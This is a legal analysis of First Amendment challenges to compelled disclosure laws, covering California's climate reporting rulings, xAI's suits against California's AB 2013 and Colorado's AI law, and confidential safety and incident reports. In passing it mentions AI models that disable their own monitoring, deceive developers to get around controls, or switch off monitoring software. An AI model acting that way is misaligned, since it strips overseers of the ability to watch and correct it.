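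In a passage that helps states, Smith disagreed with a group supporting the law, which had warned that a ruling for NetChoice would threaten other risk assessments. He wrote that making businesses measure and report "certain types of risks" from their services "might not create a problem". He objected to the risk California had chosen, that children would see speech the state disfavored. He contrasted this with a privacy regulation that requires large data businesses to report how many people have asked them to delete personal information. The court also declined to decide whether California could require a shorter assessment about matters such as features that prolong use. These remarks are cautious and weren't necessary to the court's result, but they are probably California's best authority for compelling an AI safety assessment.

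The court's point about censorship could be used against an AI law that requires developers to reduce the risks they find. A developer often reduces a risk by training its model to refuse certain requests. If a court treated a model's outputs as speech, the developer could argue that the state had made it a censor. The state would have a stronger response than California had, because working instructions for a nerve agent are much easier to identify than content that might upset a teenager.

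### Emissions and climate risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

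*Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued over the state's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261. Trial judge Otis Wright refused to block either law. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, but not SB 253, while it considered the appeal. At oral argument in January 2026, the judges asked how to separate standardized data from reports that depend on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*.

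The court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on November 9, 2026. SB 253 divides emissions into three groups, called scopes, and the court treated them differently.

| What a company must report | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: emissions from sources it owns or controls, such as its own trucks | Intermediate scrutiny | Reporting goes ahead |
| Scope 2: emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Reporting goes ahead |
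| Scope 3: other emissions by its suppliers, its customers and others connected to its business | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| SB 261: how climate change may affect its business, and how it plans to respond | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. High emissions may signal lower returns, so the reports "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted by WilmerHale). She added that no company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse California's climate policy. Climate change is at least as divisive as many of the subjects in AB 587, so a required fact can be commercial speech even when it bears on a political dispute.

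This definition of commercial speech is broader than the one in xAI's brief about Oregon's drug price law, because it includes information for investors. The majority rejected the business groups' argument that California should have limited the law to publicly traded companies, so a privately held AI developer could not count on escaping a similar law.

The court accepted two of California's interests as substantial: giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions. On emissions, it credited studies finding a drop of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. A state would struggle to produce a similar figure for AI safety reports. It might be able to show that developers fixed more faults once they had to publish their test results, but it could hardly show a fall in the number of catastrophes.

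The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* that California's legislature openly meant to "shame and pressure" corporations, but the majority still let companies' reports on their own emissions go ahead. In *X Corp.*, the court had likewise refused to consider whether officials wanted to pressure platforms into changing their policies. The Ninth Circuit is therefore unlikely to block an AI bill solely because its sponsor said that publicity would make developers behave better.

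The Scope 3 requirement failed because it covers other people's emissions. A carmaker, for example, would have to report those of the steel mills that supply it and of the cars its customers drive. The majority found this "diffuse third-party conduct" too loosely connected to the company's own operations for the disclosures to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement failed. Morrison Foerster explains that companies would have had to collect data from suppliers or use industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

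The problem with SB 261 was that it required companies to make judgments. To describe its climate risk, a company would have to predict new laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It would also have to say how climate change should affect its business strategy, which the majority called "a speculative and contested policy question". The court said California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly.

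Direct regulation would often cost companies far more than writing a report, but strict scrutiny requires the state to use the option that burdens speech least. A legislature that chooses disclosure because it is easier on companies may therefore have more trouble defending that choice in court than if it had regulated their conduct. Frontier AI laws raise the same problem, since a developer could argue that the state should have required specific safeguards instead.

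The level of scrutiny also affected how much an alternative to disclosure mattered. The business groups argued that California could have estimated companies' emissions itself. That argument did not defeat the requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions under intermediate scrutiny, but the Scope 3 requirement failed strict scrutiny partly because state estimates were a less burdensome alternative.

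Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined both of Smith's opinions in 2024, concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part. WilmerHale expected further review because the panel was divided. Any petition asking a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case was due around November 23, but no news of one had appeared by early December.

The trial judge must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 requirement. If it cannot, the requirement to report companies' own emissions could be blocked too, even though the Ninth Circuit found that it probably satisfies the First Amendment. Under California law, severability depends on whether the rest of a statute still reads and works properly without the invalid part, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest alone. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit blocked several provisions besides the assessment requirement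 because their wording depended on it. A legislature that wants test-score disclosures to survive a ruling against mandatory risk forecasts should put the two requirements in separate clauses.

### What separates the disclosures that survived

Three distinctions recur in these rulings, though the Ninth Circuit has not combined the rulings into a single test. Each distinction is less clear than it first appears.

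A disclosure requirement is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it asks for a measurement, such as last year's emissions from a company's own trucks, rather than a forecast, such as next decade's climate lawsuits. But AB 587 shows that a requirement to report a number can still fail if nobody can calculate the number without first settling a political question. The forecasts in SB 261 largely concerned how legislators, courts and the public would behave. Courts might be more receptive to a required prediction about how a machine will behave, and Smith's remark about measuring "certain types of risks" leaves open that possibility.

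It also matters whether a company is reporting on its own operations or on other people's conduct, and Scope 3 shows that this can be decisive by itself. Scope 3 emissions are physical quantities, and a company can report them without giving an opinion about climate policy. Yet the court allowed California to require companies to report Scope 2 emissions, which also come from someone else's equipment, usually a power plant. A plausible explanation is that the court considered what a company can reliably know as well as who caused the emissions. A company knows how much electricity it bought, but it can often only guess what its suppliers' suppliers emitted.

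A disclosure law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it requires a neutral description than if it makes a company describe itself in the state's own terms. AB 587 organized companies' reports around "disinformation" and "extremism", while SB 253 requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions without a moral label. A state can sometimes require a company's reasons too, as when the Ninth Circuit's *Stolfi* ruling (2025) let Oregon make drug makers explain their price increases. Those explanations concerned costs and profits, but a platform's reasons for removing a post may depend on its views on racism.

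### Three statements about an AI model

No court has applied these distinctions to an AI safety report, so any claim about how they would apply is an inference. Suppose a state required a developer that sells a model to publish the model's score on a virology test, the probability that the model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within two years, and the number of people who will use it for crime.

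The score resembles a Scope 1 emissions figure because it is a past measurement of the developer's own product. A court that followed *Sanchez* would probably treat the disclosure as commercial speech and apply intermediate scrutiny at most. The choice of what to count could still raise a First Amendment problem. If the state required "the percentage of extremist answers", the developer would have to decide which opinions are extremist, and *X Corp.* would be a strong precedent against the requirement.

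Requiring a developer to disclose the probability of an attack would be closer to SB 261, California's climate-risk reporting law. A developer can test whether its model gives useful help with a pathogen, but to estimate that probability it would also have to guess how many people want to build a weapon, whether they could get materials, whether the police would stop them, and what governments and other developers will do. Experts disagree widely on all of this. A court in the Ninth Circuit would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the developer could point to voluntary publication or direct safety rules as less restrictive alternatives.

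A state might try to avoid this by requiring developers to publish only the risk assessments they have already written. California made a similar argument for AB 587, which required platforms to report definitions only if they had any. Smith found this "immaterial or at least non-dispositive", because the reports still revealed the companies' opinions. The argument would be somewhat stronger for an AI law that let each developer choose its own categories and methods, since the developer would not have to restate its views in the state's terms.

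The estimate of criminal use depends partly on how people access the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can count the accounts it closed last year for writing malware. That count is a record of the developer's own decisions, and malware is easier to define than misinformation, so a requirement to disclose it would have a good chance of surviving. If a developer lets anyone download the weights, it usually cannot see what people do with them. It would have to rely on surveys, news reports or industry averages, much as companies would have done for Scope 3 emissions. A court could therefore uphold the reporting requirement for one developer and reject it for another, which would make the requirement harder to challenge on its face.

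Even when a model runs on the developer's servers, requiring the developer to forecast misuse is harder to defend than requiring it to count past cases, because a forecast depends on strangers' intentions, and the developer has no special knowledge of those.

### Safety assessments as engineering reports

The state's best reply is that an AI safety assessment describes the hazards of a product. An engineer who inspects a bridge may predict how much weight it will bear and how it is likely to fail. Her report relies on professional judgment, but it is not a political opinion. On this view, a developer that reports how its model might fail is making the same kind of judgment, and the law does not require it to say whether AI is good for society or whether governments should slow its development.

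*NetChoice* gives this argument some support, because the court objected to an assessment of speech that might harm children and left room for assessments of other risks. *Sanchez* also supports it, because the majority compared emissions reports to product warnings, which often describe what may happen when a customer uses a product. A carmaker's report on how its brakes perform in the rain is about the car, even though the customer is driving. Similarly, the state can argue that a model's ability to find security flaws is a property of the model, whoever uses it.

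Developers could answer that the danger from AI is publicly controversial, and that requiring a developer to write about "catastrophic risk" forces it to accept that the subject deserves a report. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company that reports its emissions also has to treat them as worth reporting, and the majority in *Sanchez* did not regard that as endorsing California's climate policy. A developer could also write that it considers the risk negligible, if the law let it reach that conclusion.

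A better objection is that bridge engineers have agreed methods and long records of bridges that stood or fell, while AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes. Two competent teams could study the same model and give very different estimates of the risk. The less a result depends on shared methods, the more it looks like the subjective assessments that the majority rejected in SB 261. The state's reply should therefore succeed for test results and for known faults, such as a model that disables its own monitoring in a simulated task. It may also succeed for forecasts based closely on such tests, such as an estimate of how often the fault will recur.

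The argument that a required disclosure is factual is least convincing when the state requires a developer to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineering can help estimate how often a system will fail, but someone still has to decide how many failures the benefits justify. Developers make that decision every time they release a model, but under *X Corp.*, the state is not entitled to make a company report an opinion just because the company has already formed it.

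## xAI's lawsuits against the California and Colorado AI laws

California's AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as the sources and size of their training data, so it should be easier to defend than a law that makes a company give opinions about risk. The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's challenge to the law will still matter well beyond training data, because few appeals courts have considered a disclosure law written for AI. In its other suit, over Colorado's SB 24-205, xAI complained instead that the state wanted to change what the company's model, Grok, tells users.

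### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and it reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website. The statute's twelve topics, listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, come down to these:

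- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- how the data serves the system's intended purpose;
- whether it includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
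- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially.

The developer may give sizes as ranges. The law exempts systems used solely for security, aircraft operation or national defense. Popular AI notes that it does not exempt small companies, and LawAI, a legal research group, points out that it has no exception for trade secrets.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. An analysis for a California Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to do so. It is unclear how much detail the state will demand. Sokhansanj (2026) observed in January that the statute does not define "high-level summary" and that the attorney general had given no guidance (*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

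Developers have kept their summaries general. OpenAI lists broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and says it began collecting data around 2018. Anthropic and xAI have also posted summaries, and xAI's lists similarly broad groups, such as public internet data. xAI's suit is therefore largely about further disclosures that California might demand. When it asked for an injunction, the company described the threat as enforcement "for failing to provide sufficiently detailed disclosures".

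### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It set out its free speech claim most fully a few weeks later, in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

xAI's lawyers argued that AB 2013 is content-based because it makes the company say particular things about its models. They relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. That share was a fact, so *Riley* shows that a state can violate the First Amendment by compelling facts as well as opinions. But the Court treated charitable solicitation as fully protected speech, so xAI still had to explain why a description of a commercial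 product deserves the same protection.

xAI's lawyers also called the law viewpoint-based. They said that by exempting models for security, aviation and defense, California had decided that some ideas are important enough to keep secret and others are not. Sokhansanj finds this argument weak, and it is hard to see what viewpoint an exemption for aircraft control systems favors. A Senate committee's analysis gave xAI somewhat better support, because it described the law as a way to "identify and mitigate biases". xAI inferred that California hoped to change models' output by making developers disclose their training data. Disclosure does sometimes have that effect, but the law does not require developers to report on bias or reduce it.

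xAI also argued that consumers care how well a model works, and that only its rivals would know how to use information about datasets. It said that reports from developers or outside certifiers who test models are "far more useful to consumers", and that AB 2013 does not require developers to warn the public about risks. These points may help xAI against AB 2013, but a state could also cite them to defend a safety law. California's SB 53 requires documents much like the model cards that xAI praised, along with the risk information that xAI said AB 2013 does not require.

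### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal heard argument on February 23, 2026, and denied the injunction on March 4. He followed *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Oregon's drug price reports, and thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because consumers could use them to compare AI models. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

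He was not persuaded that the law targeted a viewpoint. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but he traced it to a labor federation that supported the bill. Neither the statute nor any legislator had used it. He accepted that some customers would use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but he saw that as the customers' own choice.

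Bernal said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would have qualified the law for lenient *Zauderer* review. But he chose the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

Under that test, he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he warned that "consumer curiosity" is generally not enough to justify a disclosure law, and that evidence might later show that the summaries have little value or that California had asked for more than it needed. He therefore found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood required for an injunction.

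This last step is open to challenge. Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify its law, as Bernal wrote, and in speech cases it usually carries that burden at the injunction stage too. Yet he counted the gaps in the record against xAI. If the evidence was too thin to show whether the law went further than necessary, California had arguably not met that burden. An appeals court could reverse him for that reason alone and send the case back for a fuller record.

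Bernal also found xAI unlikely to win on its other two claims. xAI says the law takes its property by making it publish trade secrets, but it is not obvious that a general summary reveals any. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries "without apparent difficulty". xAI also says the law is unconstitutionally vague because a company cannot tell whether to write "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal thought the law's list of topics probably made the requirement clear enough. Transformer reported that rulings for xAI on these grounds would threaten other AI transparency laws less than a free speech ruling would. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets.

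AB 2013 has stayed in force throughout. Bernal paused his own proceedings while the Ninth Circuit considers the injunction.

### The briefs on appeal

xAI appealed in March. In its opening brief in May it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Much of its theory was already public, because it had criticized the ruling in the Supreme Court brief it filed in March to support the drug makers who are challenging *Stolfi*.

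xAI argued there that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning is circular. A disclosure counts as commercial speech because it would help consumers, and the state then justifies the disclosure by saying that it would help consumers. A state that wins the first point has won the second as well. There is some truth in this, and Bernal's opinion shows the problem, since he used the same usefulness to consumers at both stages. But *Central Hudson* also asks whether a law demands more than it needs, which Bernal left undecided. The Ninth Circuit has since shown that the category of commercial speech has limits, by refusing in *Sanchez* to include companies' reports on emissions by their suppliers and customers.

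xAI's lawyers also compared silence with speech. If Oregon had forbidden drug makers to explain their prices, they wrote, a court would surely have applied strict scrutiny, so it should do the same when Oregon orders them to explain. The usual answer, based on *Zauderer*, is that a ban takes information away from buyers while a disclosure supplies it. That answer is less satisfying for a company whose product depends on information its competitors lack. In its reply brief in September, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

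In its July 15 brief, California described the summaries as factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and see where their biases or limitations might come from. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes the state as claiming "an important governmental interest" in transparency. Mentioning bias is risky because it gives xAI a reason to repeat that California is interested in what models say. California could reply that buyers may want to know about a model's slant even though the state doesn't prefer any particular one.

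The supporting briefs were filed a week later. The most detailed available response to xAI is from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), which filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit's 2019 ruling on Berkeley's phone notice is a strong precedent for doing so, because it did not require a risk of deception. That ruling binds trial judges in California, and Bernal's main reason for avoiding *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with it.

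LASST also answers xAI's attempts to distinguish earlier cases. xAI had argued that Oregon's drug makers report to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. LASST replies that Oregon then publishes most of what it receives. xAI had also said that it has no economic reason to make the disclosures, and LASST points out that drug companies have no economic reason to list side effects either. LASST adds that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data was a trade secret. The two uses of the comparison are not quite inconsistent, since a food company can print its ingredients and still keep its recipe secret, but California draws roughly the same distinction when it describes a high-level summary.

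The hardest question is whether AB 2013 resembles AB 587, the law on social media reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Developers write AB 2013 summaries in their own words, and most of the topics they must cover are dates, quantities or sources. xAI concentrates on the two topics that concern purposes: how the data furthers the system's intended use, and why the developer cleaned it. LASST says that nobody disputes why developers clean data, which is true of deleting duplicates. But if a developer removed text because it considered the text hateful or false, an explanation would come close to the opinions about content that *X Corp.* protected. A developer could probably satisfy the statute with a blander explanation, but xAI is still most likely to win something on these two topics.

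According to LASST, xAI has dropped its argument that the required information is nonfactual or controversial. If so, the case will depend less on the summaries themselves than on whether courts should apply a lenient test to any company that does not want to disclose. The Knight Institute addresses that question most directly and calls for a relaxed standard. It finds no sign of an undue burden on xAI and says transparency helps people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers. That last point makes the law look more valuable, but a challenger could use it to argue that the subject is public affairs rather than commerce.

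*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against people using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so without some disclosure. AB 2013 might help a little, since a developer must say whether and why it cleaned its data, but a biosecurity researcher would learn almost nothing from a summary that reads "we filtered the data for safety." A safety purpose would justify the law better than curiosity would, but under *Central Hudson* courts normally weigh the reasons the state itself gives, and California has mostly talked about consumers.

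### What the Ninth Circuit could decide

At the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. Her question resembles xAI's complaint that *Stolfi* has no limiting principle, but it is weak evidence of how she will vote, because judges often press the side they expect to support. California could propose limits, such as requiring only facts about the developer's own product, not compelling opinions, and keeping the burden proportionate to the benefit. The court had published no decision by November 28.

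The appeal concerns a preliminary injunction, so the judges could decide it without saying much about AI or the First Amendment. They could also write an opinion that governs most disclosure laws in the western states.

| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction refused because xAI has not shown enough yet | Stays in force while the case continues | Small; each state still needs its own evidence |
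| Injunction refused under *Zauderer* | Stays in force, and xAI's free speech claim becomes hard to win | Required facts become much safer; required opinions about risk remain exposed |
| xAI wins because California's evidence was too thin, or only on the two "purpose" topics | Court blocks all or part of it for xAI, or sends the case back | States need better records, and clauses that ask for reasons become riskier |
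| xAI wins because strict scrutiny applies whenever a state makes a silent company speak | Court probably blocks it for xAI | Most duties to publish become very hard to defend |

xAI brought its free speech claim as an as-applied challenge, so an injunction on that ground might protect only xAI. The court's reasoning would reach further. It would bind federal judges hearing a case about SB 53, while judges in New York and Illinois could treat it as persuasive or ignore it.

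Supporters of AI transparency laws worry about the kind of ruling described in the last row. Transformer reported that such a ruling could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, inside or outside AI. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that joined the LASST brief, told Transformer that xAI's chances of winning were "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be severe.

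Such a ruling also seems unlikely at this stage because a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit normally has to follow the court's earlier published opinions. *Stolfi* treated required reports as commercial speech even though the companies had not chosen to speak, and *Sanchez*, decided nine days before the argument, did the same for companies' reports on their own emissions. The panel could distinguish those cases, but overruling them would normally take a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, or the Supreme Court if it takes the drug makers' case. LASST has prepared for that by arguing that the Berkeley phone case and another 2019 decision would support AB 2013 even without *Stolfi*.

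Even if California won under *Central Hudson*, states could still face repeated requests for injunctions. Ben Rashkovich, a LASST lawyer, told Transformer that such requests could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Intermediate scrutiny encourages these requests because courts judge each law on its own evidence, and a company can always argue that the evidence is weak. That would hurt SB 53 more than AB 2013, because it is harder to gather evidence that safety frameworks work.

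### The Colorado suit

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, housing, education, health care and lending. It required developers to guard against algorithmic discrimination, manage risks and make certain disclosures. Colorado had postponed the law once, to June 30, 2026, before xAI sued in April.

xAI claimed that the law would make it alter Grok to fit the state's views on fairness when the company wanted the model to be "maximally truth seeking", according to Ho (2026), in *Musk's xAI Just Filed a Constitutional Challenge Against Colorado's AI Law*. The company also argued that the law was vague and that it burdened interstate commerce. NetChoice called the Colorado mandates "vague and amorphous" in a statement quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions.

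xAI's claim that Colorado compels its speech through Grok is harder to get started than a claim against a disclosure law, but more powerful if it succeeds. California requires xAI to publish a summary, so the First Amendment applies whether or not a court considers Grok's outputs speech. Against Colorado, xAI would first have to win the unsettled argument that a model's outputs are speech, and that the speech is the company's own.

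If xAI cleared that hurdle, Colorado could not have used the lenient tests for disclosures. A developer can add its own comments to a required summary it dislikes, but a law that changes a model's answer keeps the original answer from the user. If the state objected to the original answer because of the view it expressed, the law would be viewpoint-based. The Supreme Court had already held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a website designer create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected.

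Colorado's best defense would have been that its law regulated decisions. A model that scores job applicants or recommends refusing a loan helps determine what happens to a person, and a state can forbid discrimination in hiring even though employers use words to hire people. This defense works well for a résumé screener but poorly for Grok answering questions about politics. xAI's description of the law as a rule about truth was strongest for those political conversations, but the law was least likely to apply to them, since SB 24-205 did not cover a system merely because it discussed politics.

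The two suits also threaten different kinds of AI safety law. A ruling that Colorado may not reshape a model's answers would be a precedent against requiring developers to train models to refuse certain requests, though a state has a far better reason to block instructions for making a nerve agent than Colorado has for its law. The ruling would do little to stop a state from requiring developers to publish test results.

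Colorado has repealed the law, and courts can rarely rule on a repealed law, so the suit is unlikely to establish whether a state may regulate outputs in this way. A new claim would have to challenge whatever duties remain in Colorado law.

### The December 2025 executive order

The Justice Department joined xAI's Colorado suit as a result of an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025. In the order, Trump criticized Colorado's law by name, saying that it may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also told the attorney general to create the AI Litigation Task Force.

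The executive order directed the Commerce Department to publish a review of state AI laws that identifies at least those that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order does not explain which disclosure laws are unconstitutional. A president's opinion on that point does not bind a court, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

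The order also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. The administration was thus willing to consider compelled disclosure under federal law. That may be sensible policy, but it would raise the same First Amendment problem, because if strict scrutiny applies when California makes a silent company speak, it also applies when a federal agency does so.

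The Justice Department has so far helped xAI in court mainly against laws about what AI systems produce. Colorado's law, as xAI described it, would have changed Grok's answers, and Minnesota's "nudify" ban also restricts what a tool may produce. Neither case requires the department to argue that a state cannot make a developer publish facts about a model. That argument would be awkward for the federal government, which enforces many disclosure laws of its own.

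## Reports to government, incident notices and outside auditors

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information to the public. Frontier AI laws also require some reports that only officials will read, and Illinois will require developers to submit to an outside audit. Developers are likely to challenge confidential safety reports by citing a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state disclosure rule even though the state meant to keep the information secret. A confidential report still seems less like compelled speech than a public one, because customers and voters never see it.

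### The donor list case

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) concerned Schedule B, a tax form on which charities list donors who gave more than $5,000 in a year. California required every charity that raised money in the state to submit a copy, to help the state investigate fraud. Two conservative groups that had received threats refused, arguing that donors would stop giving. They also had reason to doubt California's promise of secrecy, because one of them had found nearly 2,000 confidential forms on the attorney general's website, as the Court recounted.

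The Court ruled for the charities, 6–3. It applied exacting scrutiny, which falls between intermediate and strict scrutiny. The disclosure must be substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it, but the state need not use the least restrictive means. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was an important interest, but California required the forms from about 60,000 charities each year and hardly used them. The trial court found no concrete instance in which having a form in advance helped an investigation. If the state suspected a particular charity, it could have sent a subpoena or an audit letter. Keeping the forms confidential was not enough to make the rule constitutional, because it reduced the deterrent to donors without removing it.

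The decision protects freedom of association and builds on a 1958 case in which Alabama demanded the NAACP's membership lists at a time when known members risked their jobs and safety. A model's score on a virology test does not reveal who belongs to a group, so the ruling does not directly apply to a technical safety report. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021) notes that only three justices endorsed exacting scrutiny for all disclosure rules that burden association. Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and two others did not choose between the standards because California would have lost under either. The report also notes that courts may review factual disclosures about a company's own products more leniently.

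Some requests for safety information could still reveal people's associations. If someone used a model to plan an attack on a power station, the developer's report might include the user's name and months of conversation, some of it about a political group. A demand for the names of advocacy groups that a developer funds would be even closer to the donor case. A legislature can avoid most of the problem by letting developers omit users' identities unless an investigator has a specific reason to ask for them.

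The Court returned to the subject on April 29, 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a group of pregnancy centers that oppose abortion, for its donors' names, addresses, telephone numbers and employers. Lower courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no judge had yet ordered it to comply. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that the subpoena itself harmed the group by deterring donors, even if only officials would see the names (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court decided that First Choice could sue but did not invalidate the subpoena. The ruling lets organizations challenge such demands earlier, but it does not extend the donor case to information unrelated to association.

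Given the donor case, a state that collects safety reports should have evidence that someone reads and acts on them, even where exacting scrutiny does not apply.

### Reports that companies already file

American companies have had to report accidents and finances to the government for decades, and a ruling that requiring confidential safety reports violates the First Amendment would put many of those duties in doubt. Few companies appear to have argued that such requirements are unconstitutional on that ground.

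| Report | Who receives it | Compelled speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, unexpected side effects of a drug | Food and Drug Administration | No leading case |
| Aircraft accidents | National Transportation Safety Board | No leading case |
| Workplace deaths and severe injuries | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | No leading case |
| Cash payments of more than $10,000 to a business | Internal Revenue Service | Failed in the Eighth Circuit, 1995 |
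| Shares held by large investment managers | Securities and Exchange Commission | Failed in the D.C. Circuit, 2011, as far as it concerned filing with the agency |

In *United States v. Sindel*, a lawyer left his clients' names off the form for reporting large cash payments. The Eighth Circuit rejected his free speech argument because the form only required him to give the government information, not to spread a message he disagreed with. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC*, an investment adviser wanted to keep its holdings secret. The D.C. Circuit held that the SEC could demand a list of them for its own use, but it did not rule on publication because the SEC had not yet decided whether to keep the list confidential.

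These two rulings are probably a state's best authorities for treating a report to officials differently from a statement to the public. Neither binds the federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, and both came before *NIFLA* made compelled speech claims easier to win. Courts can also strike down a requirement to file with an agency. The D.C. Circuit's conflict minerals ruling covered the disputed phrase in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission as well as on their websites, although those filings were public.

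Companies seem never to have challenged mandatory accident and side-effect reports in court on First Amendment grounds. The lack of challenges supports the government's position less than a favorable ruling would. Even the Supreme Court's 1974 decision upholding mandatory bank reports of large cash transactions, *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, rejected other constitutional objections but found the First Amendment claim premature. Still, drug makers and airlines have good lawyers and many reasons to dislike these duties, so their failure to bring such cases suggests they did not expect to win.

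### Incident notices and confidential forecasts

The comparison with accident reports works best for incident notices, in which a developer tells officials what happened, when, and to which system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the notice in a version of the bill from shortly before it passed. A developer would give the date of a "critical safety incident", describe it briefly and plainly, explain why it qualified as one, and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

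Most of that is fact, but a developer has to make a judgment to explain why an incident qualifies. The bill's definition included a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers who agree about what the model did could still disagree about whether it met that standard. A developer could then object that it concedes its model is dangerous just by filing a notice.

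Drug regulation offers a solution. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, a company that reports a side effect does not admit by reporting it that its drug was the cause, and may deny that it was. A similar clause in an AI law would let a developer report an incident and add that it considers the danger slight. A legislature could also define incidents by events, such as an unauthorized copy of the weights leaving the company's servers, so that deciding whether to report would require less opinion.

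A requirement to submit confidential assessments of future risk is harder to defend. The same version of SB 53 required the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Late amendments had removed these assessments from the public reports. The bill exempted the summaries from the state's public records law and limited access to officials with a specific need to know.

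Those precautions help but may not be enough, because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in *NetChoice v. Bonta* to assessments that the state was also going to keep confidential. California would have to argue that its assessments cover a different subject. The businesses in *NetChoice* had to judge which online content might harm children. A developer assessing its internal use of a model would consider, for example, whether an AI agent that writes the company's code could switch off the software that monitors the agent. That question concerns the security of the company's own systems, and the public reads none of the model's output. The summary would still be vulnerable where it discussed the odds of a catastrophe rather than tests of the agent.

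### Admitting an evaluator

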